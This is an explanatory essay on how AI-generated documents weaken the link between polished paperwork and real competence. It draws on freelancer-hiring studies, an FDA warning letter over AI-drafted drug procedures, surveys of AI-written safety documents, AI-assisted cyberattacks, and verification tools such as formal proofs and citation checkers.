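In Kano, academic physicians who read the health workers' records saw a clear improvement with AI, while physicians who had met the same patients saw little. Most people who deal with an organization, like the academics, judge it from documents. A homeowner choosing a roofer, a bank considering a loan and an inspector deciding which factories to visit all see documents before they see any work, and may never see the work.

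### Why good documents used to mean something

A document can reveal competence in two ways. People who don't know how to cut the power to a machine safely can't write down the steps, so the contents show what the writer knows. Writing also usually takes incompetent people longer. The economist Michael Spence described this second effect, called signaling, in 1973, using education as his main example.

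Suppose a small builder would spend up to 30 hours to win a contract. A sound builder can write a convincing safety plan in 10 hours, while a weak one would need 60. Only the sound builder writes the plan, so a customer who insists on a good one gets a sound builder without knowing anything about construction. If AI cuts the job to one hour for both, both send a good plan and the customer can't use it to tell them apart.

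### An inspector who follows up poor documents

In an invented example, an inspector is responsible for 1,000 firms, 200 of them weak, and visits every firm whose documents are visibly poor. AI improves the documents but changes nothing else about the firms.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak firms with poor documents | 140 of 200 (70%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Sound firms with poor documents | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
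| Visits | 220 | 60 |
| Visits that find a weak firm | 64% | 33% |
| Weak firms the inspector misses | 60 | 180 |
| Weak firms among those with good documents | 60 of 780 (8%) | 180 of 940 (19%) |

Before AI, good documents were reassuring because only 8 percent of the firms that had them were weak. With AI, 19 percent are weak, almost the same share as among all firms, so an inspector learns almost nothing from good documents.

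The inspector now has time for 160 more visits. If they choose the firms at random from the 940 with good documents, they will find about 31 more weak ones, for a total of 51. Finding 140 again would take nearly 690 visits in all, more than three times as many as before.

The number of firms with poor documents has also fallen from 220 to 60. In a real industry, this might be progress if weak firms followed their better procedures, but the documents alone can't show whether they do. The inspector would see a warning sign in the results, since the share of visits that find a weak firm has halved, but a homeowner who hires one roofer in twenty years has no such record.

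### Proposals that stopped predicting good work

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures how AI changes the value of documents in hiring, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the hiring website Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The freelancers are in effect one-person businesses, and they apply with a price and a short written proposal.

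Galdin and Silbert had a language model score freelancers' proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how well the proposal was tailored to the job post, including whether the freelancer had clearly read it and understood the task. The rest depended on general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. Employers had reason to favor better proposals, because the freelancers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Better proposals were mostly a sign of effort. Freelancers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on an application, but those who took longer wrote better proposals and did better work.

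In April 2023, the freelancing website gave paying members a button that wrote proposals for them. Proposals had an average score of 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those written with the button averaged 11.9. By spring 2024, a better proposal no longer predicted a good result, and employers had started to rely on other measures. For each measure, the table shows the price cut that would have helped a freelancer as much as being one standard deviation better.

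| | Before ChatGPT | Spring and summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation score, based mostly on past work | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected effort. Among proposals written with the button, scores were lower when the freelancer had spent longer on the application.

### Did customers end up with worse work?

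Galdin and Silbert modeled the freelance market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers had little except price to compare.

Employers were hardly affected in the simulation, because they paid about 5 percent less for the weaker work. But a lower price compensates only the buyer. If a factory hires a cheaper, less competent firm to write its safety procedures, the machinists bear the risk without benefiting from the lower price.

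The simulation probably overstates the real change, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. It also leaves out any help AI gave freelancers with the coding itself. In the actual data, the share of jobs completed after ChatGPT's release was 99 percent of its earlier level.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also found no sign of harm to customers. They studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs on the same website, from the months before and after the button appeared in 2023. Freelancers who had written the least tailored proposals improved the most. The link between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, while the link between reputation and a reply grew 22 percent stronger. Yet employers filled and completed as many jobs as before, at similar prices.

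This is good evidence that customers adapted, but completion is a crude measure. A customer will mark a website as finished if it works, even if it has security flaws that neither the customer nor the freelancer noticed. Experienced employers discounted tailored proposals more than inexperienced employers did, so people who rarely hire are probably the easiest to mislead.

A reputation is harder to fake than a proposal, but it takes time to build. Before AI, a capable newcomer could win a first job with a proposal that showed they understood the task. Newcomers now write proposals as good as anyone's, but employers give them less credit for it. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that visible facts such as reputation and country explained only about 3 percent of the differences in freelancers' ability, so employers who now rely on those facts instead of proposals may be using a weaker guide.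 In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for valuable jobs, or paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.

Conventional job applications show a similar pattern. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weak applicants' cover letters the most, but did not get them more interviews. The improvement was mainly in the standard passages, which matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people, but this helps those writers only if recruiters can identify their letters.

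### A hiring test that beginners finished more often

A sample of someone's work might seem a more reliable way to judge them than a letter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a test that a US company had used to hire data scientists. The participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight described themselves as experienced in data analysis, and twelve said they were not.

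The task was to predict which employees would leave a company. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a substitute for that record. The agent tended to build the substitute from the same facts it then used for the prediction. For example, it might label people who work long hours as leavers, then find that long hours predict leaving. Such a model appears more than 90 percent accurate but gives no information about who will leave.

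Six of the twelve beginners handed in a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work scored somewhat higher for validity, at 59 percent against the beginners' 50 percent. Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11, including four experts, built one with the circular flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

Two designers with little experience of data analysis completed every part of the task, but afterwards they could not explain how their models worked or point out that the data didn't record who had left. An employer who judged them by the number of parts they finished would have preferred them to an expert who spent the half hour exploring the data. Ma and colleagues suggest that employers ask candidates to defend and extend their work, for instance in a short discussion.

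The study is small and presents its results as ideas to test. The real hiring test allowed several days, which would have given the experts time to finish. But customers often compare bids that firms had very little time to prepare, and they seldom discuss how each firm did its calculations.

### Workslop

Colleagues can recognize empty work more easily than customers can, because they have to use it. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* describes "workslop" as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance, such as a slick presentation or code with no explanation. BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025.

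According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, 40 percent of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to sort out. Respondents estimated that 15.4 percent of the work content they received was workslop. About 40 percent of it came from coworkers at their own level, and 18 percent went from staff to their managers.

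BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent of employees who received workslop, since 4,000 people at $186 a month come to $8.9 million a year. On the same assumptions, a ten-person firm would lose about $9,000 a year.

These numbers should be read with caution. BetterUp's summary of the findings ends by promoting the company's product as the solution. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced what they received, and the cost figures are based on their own estimates of the time they spent. People also wasted time on colleagues' bad memos before AI, and these figures do not show how many hours.

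The survey can count only the workslop that people noticed. Recipients noticed a good deal of it, and 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that they came to see the senders as less creative, capable and reliable. Within a company, sending empty work can therefore damage a person's reputation even if the work is polished. A customer who receives the same kind of document from a small firm may not know enough to notice that it is empty.

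### Do AI users overrate their own work?

Organizations also use documents to judge themselves. An owner who spends a weekend failing to write a safety plan learns that the firm needs help. If AI produces a fluent plan in five minutes, the owner doesn't get that warning and may assure customers in good faith that everything is in order.

Fernandes and colleagues gave ChatGPT to everyone in their first experiment on logic problems, so they could not tell whether AI makes people overconfident. In their second experiment, they included a control group and offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment. People with AI scored 13.3 on average and believed they had scored 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and believed they had scored 13.6. Both groups overrated themselves by almost four points, so AI did not make people more overconfident about their totals.

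AI assistance made users more confident in their wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI users' average confidence was 86 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. Without AI, the figures were 78 and 73. Neither group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones very well, but someone who double-checks only the answers that feel doubtful would probably recheck fewer of their mistakes when using AI.

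Other experiments also give little support to the idea that AI always inflates people's opinion of themselves:

- In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), with 704 participants, people underestimated how well they would do on a six-question test. Those who had used AI did so by 0.5 questions and those who had not by 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance.
- In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners were overconfident with or without a language model, but those who had one were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their scores more closely.
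- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had not been given AI expected it to raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points. The real gain was 3.9 points, and students in the AI group, most of whom had used it, predicted 3.0.

The student results suggest that people's exaggerated expectations of AI become more realistic with experience, at least when they have a test score to learn from. People can still misjudge AI when they have nothing to compare it with. In three studies with 2,691 participants, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people expected AI to save time on simple tasks that took longer with it.

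It is not clear that beginners overrate themselves more than experts when both use AI. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the second logic experiment, the gap in overrating between the weakest and strongest quarters, measured in standard deviations, was about half as wide with AI as without it. Some of that narrowing is probably automatic, because AI users' scores were closer together. In the first experiment, the lowest scorers still overrated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged themselves slightly less accurately, so teaching owners how AI works may not help them judge their own results.

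One measure in the hiring test suggests the opposite. Before the test, seven of the twelve beginners overstated how involved they stayed in AI-assisted work, and none understated it. Of the eight experts, three overstated their involvement and five understated it. Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their work, but it was no better.

Koch cites experiments that may explain why people misjudge AI's work. In one, by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in the AI's answers but no better at recognizing wrong ones. In another, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgment rose and fell with the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. People at a weak firm who read a long, confident answer could therefore become more confident in themselves without learning anything.

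Better habits can help people judge their own understanding more accurately. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several ways for students to work with a language model. Students who had to explain the material to their future selves judged their own understanding most accurately, although they found the exercise more tiring.

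### What poor prose used to hide

Documents were never a fair test of competence. The mechanic who knew machines but wrote badly would have failed it, and so might an excellent roofer who has to write quotes in a second language. In the inspector example, inspectors visited 80 sound firms before AI only because their documents were poor, and with AI that number falls to 40. Real firms that do good work but have poor documents also lose customers, who never find out about the mistake.

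Cui, Dias and Ye cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and colleagues of older writing software that did not use generative AI. The software improved job seekers' chances of being hired, and their employers were no less satisfied. This suggests that poor writing had been keeping capable people out of work.

How much a market gains from removing that bias depends on how much its customers cared about writing before AI. On Freelancer.com, where about half of the freelancers came from India or Pakistan, employers before ChatGPT paid more for tailored proposals, but Galdin and Silbert could not detect that they paid more for good English or the other general qualities. AI therefore weakened a useful signal there without removing much unfairness. Customers who cannot judge a tailored proposal, and so go by spelling and layout, were probably turning away more good firms and have more to gain. Expert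 readers are harder to sway with either good or bad writing. Federal judges, for example, dismissed citation-heavy complaints that showed signs of AI use.

A firm can use AI to express what it knows or to supply knowledge it lacks, and the resulting documents may look identical. A customer could tell which by phoning the owner and asking a question the document does not answer. But if customers come to rely on phone calls and interviews, a roofer who struggles with the language will be at a disadvantage again.

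## What happens to safety in industries made up of many small firms?

A customer who hires the wrong freelancer mostly loses money. When a builder, food producer or drug maker does bad work, it often hurts workers, neighbors or people who bought the product from someone else, none of whom saw the firm's documents. Many of these firms are in fragmented industries, made up of many small firms with no dominant one to set and enforce standards. A car maker can send engineers to its suppliers' factories and drop the suppliers that fail, but no one does this for small roofing firms.

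### Why the weakest firms matter most

Suppose a trade has 100 firms. Ninety of them are careful, and each has a serious accident once in 100 years. The other ten are careless, and each has one every five years. The careful firms together cause 0.9 accidents a year and the careless ones cause 2, or about 70 percent of the total.

If AI halved the risk at every careful firm, it would prevent 0.45 accidents a year, while cutting the risk at the ten careless firms by a quarter would prevent 0.5. If AI halved the risk at the careful firms but raised it by a quarter at the careless ones, because their owners trusted bad procedures, accidents would rise slightly even though 90 percent of firms had become much safer.

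Regulators can't watch careless firms closely because they don't know which firms are careless. An agency with 100 inspectors who each visit 100 sites a year would need ten years to visit 100,000 firms once. Between visits, it has to rely on written policies and procedures, which the law often requires even tiny firms to have. According to *OHS in New Brunswick*, a guide from the small-business association CFIB, any business in that Canadian province with five or more employees must have a written safety policy. A business with more than 20 needs a full safety program, including written work procedures and a system for identifying hazards.

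Such rules make somebody at the firm think about what could go wrong. An owner who gets the documents from an AI system in five minutes can comply without doing so. The documents are then also less useful to an inspector deciding which firms to visit, as in the invented example of the inspector with 1,000 firms.

### A drug maker that relied on AI

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labeled for shingles and genital herpes. Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days there in October 2025. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to the owner dated April 2, reports their findings.

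The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents to help the firm follow FDA rules. The agents had produced the drugs' specifications, the firm's procedures, and its master production records, which set out how workers should make each batch. Nobody had properly checked these documents. The firm had also shipped its drugs without process validation, which is gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner said she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her.

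The investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm sold its products without testing them for harmful microbes. It accepted suppliers' certificates for ingredients without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable, even for a type of ingredient that has killed people in other countries when contaminated. The firm's quality unit, the staff who are supposed to approve procedures and release batches, had not made sure that anyone reviewed the production records before release.

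The FDA did not object to the use of AI, but it wrote that a firm using AI to draft documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules. If Purolea starts making drugs again, an authorized person in its quality unit will have to review and clear anything an AI agent produces. But a reviewer needs to know the rules to see what is missing. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought Purolea's basic problem was that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong."

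An omission is especially hard for such a reader to find. An experienced worker might notice a wrong temperature, but a missing requirement leaves no text to question. In *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, a blog post for an association of pharmaceutical engineers, Hubmayr points out that a professional-looking procedure can leave out something as basic as process validation without any sign of a gap.

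The danger also extends beyond the firm that uses the AI. Many drug companies pay contractors to make, test or package their products, and the FDA holds the company responsible for what its contractors do. Hubmayr therefore advises companies to ask their contractors where they use AI and who checks the results. Purolea had agreed to stop production by the time the FDA wrote to it, but its unexpired drugs were still in distribution. The FDA asked the owner how she would verify that they met their specifications.

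### What would the firm have done without AI?

Purolea is a single case, and the FDA sends warning letters only to firms that fail. If another small drug maker learned about process validation from a chatbot and carried it out, that would not appear in any warning letter. Hubmayr describes the Purolea letter as the first FDA warning letter to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing. That could mean that such cases are rare, or that investigators seldom learn how a firm wrote its documents, which in this case the owner told them.

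It is also unclear whether AI made the firm more dangerous. Hubmayr calls much of the letter routine, including the dirty premises, missing tests and unreviewed records, so drug makers evidently failed in these ways before they had AI. The AI agents also did not cause leaves to get into the premises. If the owner would otherwise have written the procedures herself, knowing as little as she did, the drugs would probably have been just as unsafe and the paperwork worse.

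But without AI, she might have hired a consultant, who would very likely have mentioned process validation early on, or she might have found the rules too complicated and stuck to cosmetics. If she would have done either, AI did harm by making an expert seem unnecessary, as it may have done for some people who sued without a lawyer. The FDA's letter doesn't show what she would have done.

The owner's explanation also deserves some caution, since she had an obvious reason to blame the software. Much depends on what she asked it. A person who asks for a procedure for mixing a cream will get one, but may never hear about the other legal requirements for selling it. A current model would almost certainly list process validation if asked about those requirements, and might well mention it unasked, but the owner would still have had to act on the answer.

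### What goes wrong in AI-written safety documents

New Brunswick's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafeNB, has seen similar gaps at ordinary employers. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) lists the problems the regulator has found in AI-written safety documents. Some documents referred to other provinces' laws or to American standards. Others were inaccurate, omitted required procedures, or left out hazards specific to the workplace. The regulator did not say how common these errors were, but its list is more informative than one firm's account because its inspectors see documents from many firms.

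An employer can correct a reference to the wrong province's law by looking up the right one, but noticing that a hazard has been left out requires knowing the workplace. A small firm's owner often knows it better than a consultant who visits for a day, but may not think to tell the AI system that the forklift route crosses the door to the break room.

In August 2026, safety staff at Michigan Technological University warned in a set of slides that the most dangerous drafts are mostly correct but lack the precise controls that keep people alive. They think understaffed teams correct the style of such drafts instead of checking each step against the site. This is professional opinion without data behind it, but programmers similarly tested whether their AI-written code ran and not whether it was secure.

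### Twenty-five students and ChatGPT

There is a little direct evidence from construction. Before starting a job, builders are supposed to look around, list the hazards and decide how to control them. *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment* (Lawani, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 postgraduate students of construction project management with ChatGPT on one such assessment, which covered the project, tools, activities, workers and surroundings.

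The students identified 21 types of hazard, including 10 that ChatGPT missed, and ChatGPT identified 20, including 9 that the students missed. Of the 30 types found in total, the students found 70 percent and ChatGPT 67 percent. Each also proposed about 15 control measures that the other did not.

Even the combined list was probably incomplete. ChatGPT found 11 of the students' 21 hazards, or 52 percent. If it also found 52 percent of all the hazards, its 20 would imply a total of about 38, including 8 that neither the students nor ChatGPT found. This method, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that the two lists are independent. But both will tend to include the obvious hazards, so the true total is probably higher.

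The pilot was small and involved students, not working builders. It compares ChatGPT with 25 people, whereas a self-employed builder working alone would probably list fewer than 21 hazards and could gain more from its suggestions. Counting types of hazard also ignores how serious each one is, so a list of 20 that omits trench collapse would score higher than a better list of ten that includes it.

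The result suggests that builders might use AI safely by walking around the site and writing their own list of hazards before asking ChatGPT for one. If they start with ChatGPT's list, they may stop there because it looks complete, and miss a third of the known hazards.

### What British industry reports

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 uses of AI collected by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Some examples came from HSE staff and others from an anonymous online survey in late 2024. Logistics, construction and manufacturing supplied the most. The most common clearly defined use was writing safety documents such as risk assessments, with about 62 examples (25.1 percent).

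One company reported that GPT-4 wrote the company's safety documents with more than 90 percent accuracy. If that means one step in ten is wrong, a ten-step procedure would contain one error on average, and about two thirds of such procedures would contain at least one. The company had managers check every document and did not use the AI for high-risk work. A ten-person firm may have no managers to check the documents and no low-risk work to try the AI on.

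Survey respondents worried about relying too much on AI, workers losing their skills, and systems failing to recognize hazards. Chambers and colleagues recruited them mainly through LinkedIn, so respondents are probably more interested in AI than most employers and probably work for larger firms. A roofer who asks a chatbot for a risk assessment in the van is unlikely to mention it in a survey run by the regulator. The examples show which uses exist but not how many firms have adopted each, so the true share of firms using AI this way could be well above or below what they suggest.

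In a more recent American survey, reported in EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), 36 percent of workers said they had come across AI-written safety documents with outdated requirements, vague or incorrect information, or missing steps, and 20 percent said they had witnessed an adverse outcome connected with such an error. Only 23 percent of safety professionals said these documents got an independent review before use.

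Tradesafe, which ran the survey, sells workplace safety products and benefits when employers worry about safety. An "adverse outcome" could be anything from an injury to a few lost hours, and several people can witness the same accident. The survey also had no comparison with documents that people wrote without AI, which can be just as outdated.

In one of its findings, 67 percent of the frontline workers said they would trust a safety policy less if they learned that AI had helped write it. Telling them might reduce misplaced trust by leading them to question a doubtful step, as the machinist in Ruth's firm might have done with her badly written procedure. It might also lead them to ignore correct steps.

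### Nobody has counted the injuries

None of these studies and surveys compares how many people were hurt at firms that use AI and at similar firms that don't, and none randomly assigns AI to firms in construction, food production, farming or small utilities such as rural water systems. Such data may exist elsewhere. The nearest equivalent is the trial in the Kenyan clinics, which found better records but no clear change in how often treatment failed.

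As in Kenya, detecting a modest benefit would take a very large trial. If 3 in 100 workers are injured each year and AI-written procedures cut that rate by a tenth, researchers would need to follow about 96,000 workers for a year. That is nearly 10,000 ten-person firms, and they would need more if injuries are concentrated in the less safe firms.

Researchers could more easily measure what workers do. An engineer could visit 200 small firms, half of them with AI-written procedures, and watch whether workers cut the power before reaching into a machine. That would at least distinguish firms whose practice has improved from those that only have better documents. The engineer should not see the documents beforehand, because a good procedure could bias the observations.

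### One omission in a thousand firms

When many small firms rely on the same AI system, their mistakes may stop being independent, because the system can lead many of them to make the same mistake (a shared error).

Suppose 1,000 small manufacturers each need a certain step in a safety procedure. If the owners write their procedures separately, each has a 5 percent chance of leaving the step out. If they all use one AI system that gives everyone the same procedure, there is a 1 percent chance that the step is missing from all of them.

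| | Each firm writes its own | All use the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that omit the step | 50 | 10 |
| What usually happens | Between 36 and 64 firms omit it | No firm omits it |
| Chance that all 1,000 firms omit it | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a procedure manual should have 200 steps, and firms that write their own omit ten on average. If an AI has a separate 1 percent chance of omitting each step, its manual will lack two on average, so each firm that uses it is safer. But if every firm's manual has the same omissions, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one step is missing from all of them. On average, the industry would have two steps that nobody performs.

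Small firms learn from one another. If 950 of 1,000 firms perform a safety step, a worker who moves from one of them to one of the other 50 may ask why it is missing. An inspector who has seen the step at the last nine factories will notice its absence at the tenth. If no firm performs it, workers and inspectors have nothing to compare with, and the omission begins to seem normal.

On the other hand, a shared error can be easier to discover through accidents. Suppose that omitting the step causes one accident per firm every 100 years. If 50 firms omit it, there is one accident every two years, which will look like bad luck. If 1,000 omit it, there are ten a year with the same cause. But in a fragmented industry each owner sees only one of the ten reports, so someone else has to compare them. A regulator or an insurer could do this if each report recorded which procedure the firm followed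 and where that procedure came from.

AI systems probably make some of the same mistakes for different owners, but not all, because owners word their questions differently and use different products. The errors WorkSafeNB found plausibly share a cause, because New Brunswick has under a million people and there is far more text online about American safety rules than about its own. Owners in any small jurisdiction face the same imbalance whichever chatbot they choose, so using different vendors may not help much. Canadian HR Reporter also describes an evaluation in which Ontario's auditor general found that nine of 20 AI systems for transcribing doctors' appointments recorded things that had never happened, such as referrals.

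Small firms shared mistakes before AI because many copied the same template. CFIB, for example, offers its members a safety policy template, and WorkSafeNB publishes sample policies. An error in one of these would reach every firm that used it. But the publisher can be expected to know New Brunswick's law, and can announce a correction to its members. An AI company can improve its model so that the next owner who asks gets a step that earlier manuals left out, but this doesn't correct the earlier manuals, and nobody has a list of the firms that have them.

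### Attackers have AI too

Unlike accidents, break-ins are deliberate, and AI has also made attackers more capable, including those who target small organizations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are using software that security professionals built to test their own clients' defenses. The software directs AI agents to search a target for weaknesses, and it runs on cheap open models or on access that criminals resell. It is faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, and it costs little to run against many targets at once. Artex, the tool that has drawn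 the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This fits a warning its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave three weeks earlier. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, he blames flaws that organizations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale.

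That is a mixed message for a firm without security staff. The protections are familiar and often free, such as installing updates automatically, requiring a second step to log in, and closing the accounts of people who have left. An owner can do much of this in an afternoon, with a chatbot explaining where to find the settings. But the firms that haven't done it are mostly those where it is nobody's job. The NCSC's example is a forgotten access key, which nobody at the firm would know to look for. An attacker might once have taken years to find it and can now do so in minutes.

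Being unimportant also used to give small firms some protection. Suppose an attacker can break into one small firm in 100 and makes $500 from each success, so that each attempt is worth $5 on average. If an attempt takes $50 of a skilled person's time, it loses money. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $1, it pays to attack every small firm, and most of the income will come from the ones with the weakest defenses.

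The NCSC says defenders have one advantage because these tools are noisy and easy to detect, but this only helps a firm if someone is monitoring its systems. A large company has staff or a contractor who will see 10,000 failed logins overnight, while a small firm may first learn of the attack from its customers.

Defenders gain from AI as well. Horne says it helps software makers find and repair flaws faster than ever, and that big suppliers now fix hundreds in a single update. A ten-person firm whose laptops update themselves gets these repairs without effort or knowledge. It doesn't get them for the old machine controller that no one dares to change, or for applications that an AI agent built, such as Ruth's payslip page, because those have no supplier to repair their security flaws.

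David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough. On December 1, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told all organizations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. A company with a security team can try to meet that deadline, but an owner who works on a roof all day can meet it only if the updates install automatically.

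Martin does not report the number of attacks or break them down by organization size, so it is not known whether small firms have suffered more than large ones.

Shared errors also do more harm when attackers can exploit them. If 1,000 firms omit the same safety step and about ten have accidents in the first year, a regulator who spots the pattern can still warn the other 990. But when an AI system has written the same security flaw into 1,000 firms' web pages, an attacker who discovers it at one firm can search for it at all the others that night.

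## Who can check the work when the organization cannot?

The FDA told Purolea that an authorized person must clear whatever an AI agent writes, and courts expect much the same of lawyers. Such rules depend on the organization employing somebody who can recognize a mistake. In Ruth's ten-person factory, the person who asked the AI for the safety procedure also signs it. Her signature makes her responsible for the procedure but doesn't help her spot the missing step.

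The knowledge needed to check the work has to come from outside the organization. The source could be software, another AI system, an expert who serves many small firms, or a court or insurer that makes carelessness expensive. None of these helps much if the staff need the expertise they lack to use the result.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Programmers usually test software by trying it on some inputs. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space that holds 100 characters without checking its length. It will pass every test with ordinary names, but a name of 101 characters will spill into neighboring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A proof covers every possible name. If the program measures each name first and copies it only when it has 100 characters or fewer, no name can overflow the space.

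In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. The checker rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it looks to a person. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author's judgment, even when the author is an AI system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a startup, in which Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, while this kind of work used to take experts years. It started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error,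 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also patched bugs along the way. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the proofs run to a billion lines.

The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests exercise, running on a simplified model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. Keles points out that people still have to trust the model, the proof checker, and above all the definition of what Claude proved. A mistake in any of them can make a valid proof worthless.

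*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what can go wrong outside the proof. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The blogger then had Claude attack it with 105 million test inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also crashed the program with a 156-byte file whose header gave its size as exabytes. The crash came from the code that reads file headers, which the agents had proved nothing about.

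Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification, but the point still matters for weak organizations. "The program never crashes" is a sensible requirement for any software and takes no knowledge of the business. Somebody at Ruth's firm has to think of the requirement that "each machinist can open only their own payslips." All 44 freelancers' programs failed to check the name on a website's certificate, and a program with that flaw could still be proved never to crash.

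So proofs should help small firms most through components they never see, such as the libraries inside software they buy, and much less with their own programs, such as Ruth's payslip page.

### Looking up the citation

The easiest check on a legal citation is whether the case exists. Hicks describes a free tool for this, Citation Lookup, that takes a user to the case a citation refers to. It checks one citation at a time, but programmers can connect their own software to the same service and check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A solo lawyer or a person without a lawyer could use it to catch invented cases, the best-known AI error, in a few minutes.

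Better models haven't removed the need for checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents and checked every case they cited. The earliest model invented or misnamed about a quarter of the cases. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors fall at random, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one error about three times in four, compared with about one time in five for the GPT-4o version. Models with access to a legal database should do much better.

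The same researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. The table shows how often the best agent, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, caught each kind of error. The last column mostly follows Hicks.

| Mistake | Caught by the GPT-5 agent | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Most | A free lookup |
| The case is real but the page is wrong | 52.8% | Reading the page |
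| The quotation is altered | 95.2% | Reading the page |
| The case is real but does not support the point | 83.2% | Reading the case carefully |
| A later court overturned the case | Not tested | A paid research service |
| The argument hurts the client | Not tested | A lawyer who knows the client |

The checks get more expensive and need more skill further down the table. The agent's overall scores also imply that more than half of its alarms were false, although Liu and Stammbach's team found that it sometimes failed because it couldn't access page numbers and other public information that commercial databases keep behind paywalls. Lawyers who can't afford those databases can't access that information there either.

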